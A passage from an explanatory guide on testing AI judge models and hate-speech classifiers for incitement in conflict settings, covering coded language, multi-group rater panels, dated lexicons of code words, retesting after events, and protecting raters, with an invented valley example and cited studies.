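UNHCR notes that UN investigators had trouble recognising some of the hate speech against the Rohingya because of subtleties in the language and the writers' use of fables and allegories. In the valley, a story about a guest who eats his host's seed corn could be a call to drive out the Velmari, but a judge model might miss this and rate it as a harmless story with a good moral.

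Similar failures followed in Ethiopia. Chala describes the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, after Facebook posts targeted him and exposed his personal details. In 2021, the whistleblower Frances Haugen told the US Senate that Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in Ethiopia. Facebook's hate speech classifiers reportedly covered two of the country's six most widely spoken languages.

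### What changes during a conflict

Coded language changes quickly, often because people are trying to avoid detection. Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*, worked with peacebuilders to build classifiers for Kenya and Sudan. During Sudan's war, people began using an Arabic term meaning "the wonderful ones" to express ethnic hatred. Even a native speaker who had not followed the online conversation could take it for a compliment. Cheboi and colleagues warn that a classifier may be out of date within months, and a judge model trained before a word changed meaning has the same problem.

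Raters usually belong to one side of the conflict or have relatives who do. Some of the Sudanese annotators read hateful posts just after atrocities in their own country, and concluded that nobody so close to a war could label them without bias. A Velmari rater might give the radio warning a 9 because her family fled after the last such warning, while a neighbour whose brother died in the same fighting might give it a 3 because he thinks the warning is true.

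Often no one can establish the facts. If neither journalists nor observers can enter the valley, a tester can't find out whether the Velmari have stored weapons, so a criterion that depends on whether a claim is false would be unusable. Raters can still judge whether a text blames the whole group and what it calls on listeners to do.

People in a country in conflict are already afraid, so a milder text may be enough to incite violence. UNHCR cites a report on Guatemala which found that speech that might carry little risk in a stable democracy could be extremely dangerous in a country with political violence and corruption.

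Governments and armed groups also have reasons to misuse the label "incitement". A staff member at an Ethiopian civil society organisation told Chala, "People use platform rules as weapons in political conflict." Rival groups report each other's posts in large numbers, whether or not the posts break any rule. A set of dangerous examples built from user reports could therefore reflect which side was better organised. Some participants who helped Cheboi and colleagues build classifiers also feared that governments would use these tools for surveillance.

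### Local panels

A sensible first step is to recruit raters who know the place and come from several sides of the conflict. Suppose a panel has two Velmari, two people from the militia's community and two from elsewhere in the country. The table gives made-up average ratings of two outputs by these raters.

| Output | Velmari raters | Militia's community | Other raters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
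| Radio warning about the Velmari | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Velmari politician's speech accusing the government of murder | 2 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Both get the same overall score, although the panel disagrees about them in opposite directions. Testers should therefore report each group's scores, or at least the size of the gap between them. They should also ask the raters to explain the gap, because one group may know of a threat that the others have missed.

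Cheboi and colleagues used a version of this method. At least three people labelled each post independently, and the whole group then discussed the posts the labellers disagreed on. Participants consistently rated these discussions among the most valuable parts of the project. The researchers advise against settling disagreements by majority vote.

The evidence that this produces better software is mixed:

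| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan: built with peacebuilders | 42% | 39% |
| Sudan: best existing Arabic model | 29% | 26% |
| Sudan: peacebuilders' earlier keyword search | 13% | 10% |
| Kenya: built with peacebuilders | 37% | 16% |
| Kenya: best existing model | 24% | 33% |

Local knowledge improves the labels, but a classifier also needs enough of them. The Sudanese classifier clearly beat the alternatives but still missed most of the hate speech. The Kenyan one had a slightly lower macro F1 than the existing model, probably because it was trained on only 70 positive examples.

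The Kenyan panel included officials from the Ministry of Interior, who know a great deal about local tensions. In a country whose government is a party to the conflict, the presence of such officials could stop other raters from speaking freely.

### Dated lexicons and retesting

The panel should also keep a lexicon of coded terms. An entry for the valley might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
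| Term | A local farming word for clearing a field |
| Ordinary use | Preparing land after the harvest |
| Coded use | Killing Velmari families |
| Who uses it this way | Militia supporters in the valley, but not farmers on the coast |
| First recorded in this sense | During last year's fighting |
| Last checked | 1 September, by four raters from three groups |

Raters and judge models should use the lexicon to help interpret a text, but a match alone should not be enough to flag it. In *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media*, Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed (2020) searched Twitter for 286 threatening phrases from several Arabic dialects. Of the 5,011 matching tweets they labelled, only 1,375 (27%) were genuine threats of physical harm. Many of the phrases also appear in harmless teasing, such as when football fans promise to slaughter a rival team.

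A tester can measure whether the lexicon helps by running the judge model with and without it. If adding the lexicon raises the judge's rating of the coded farming term when it is used in the valley but not on the coast, the judge is using the entry properly.

The panel should review the lexicon on a schedule and repeat the test after any event that could change the audience or the language, such as an election, an assassination or a massacre. A higher score after such an event could mean that the model had changed or that the country had. To separate the two, the panel can rate the old outputs again alongside new ones. In this invented example, the model receives the same requests both times:

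| Outputs | When the panel rated them | Average danger |
|---|---|---|
| March outputs | March | 2.1 |
| March outputs | September, after a shooting | 3.4 |
| September outputs | September, after a shooting | 3.9 |

The panel rated the same March texts 1.3 points more dangerous, which reflects the new situation. The remaining 0.5 points come from the new outputs. The developer may have changed the model, or the model may have had access to news of the shooting. Chance could also explain some of the difference, so each set needs enough outputs for a reliable measurement.

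### Protecting the raters

If a militia obtained the names of people who called its broadcast dangerous, it could target them. Testers should store names separately from ratings, encrypt both, and publish neither names nor details that could identify someone in a small community. Reporting each group's scores can also identify people when a group is very small, such as two people. In that case, testers should combine groups or withhold the breakdown.

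Chala kept interview recordings on encrypted media, used pseudonyms and let participants review their quotations before publication. Where local work is too dangerous, testers could recruit members of the diaspora, but people abroad may be late to learn new code words, and their relatives at home can still face reprisals.

The work is also distressing. Cheboi and colleagues recommend shorter sessions, wellbeing support and time to process what they have read. Ibrahim and colleagues offered annotators one-to-one support and told them how to get professional help. Raters should be able to stop after an attack without losing pay, even though testers need them most then.

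Publishing a current lexicon is risky because militias would learn which code words to replace, and a government could use the list to search for dissidents. But openness also has benefits. Cheboi and colleagues released their classifiers openly so that small organisations would not have to rebuild them and outsiders could find faults in them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and outdated entries, and let vetted researchers check the current ones.
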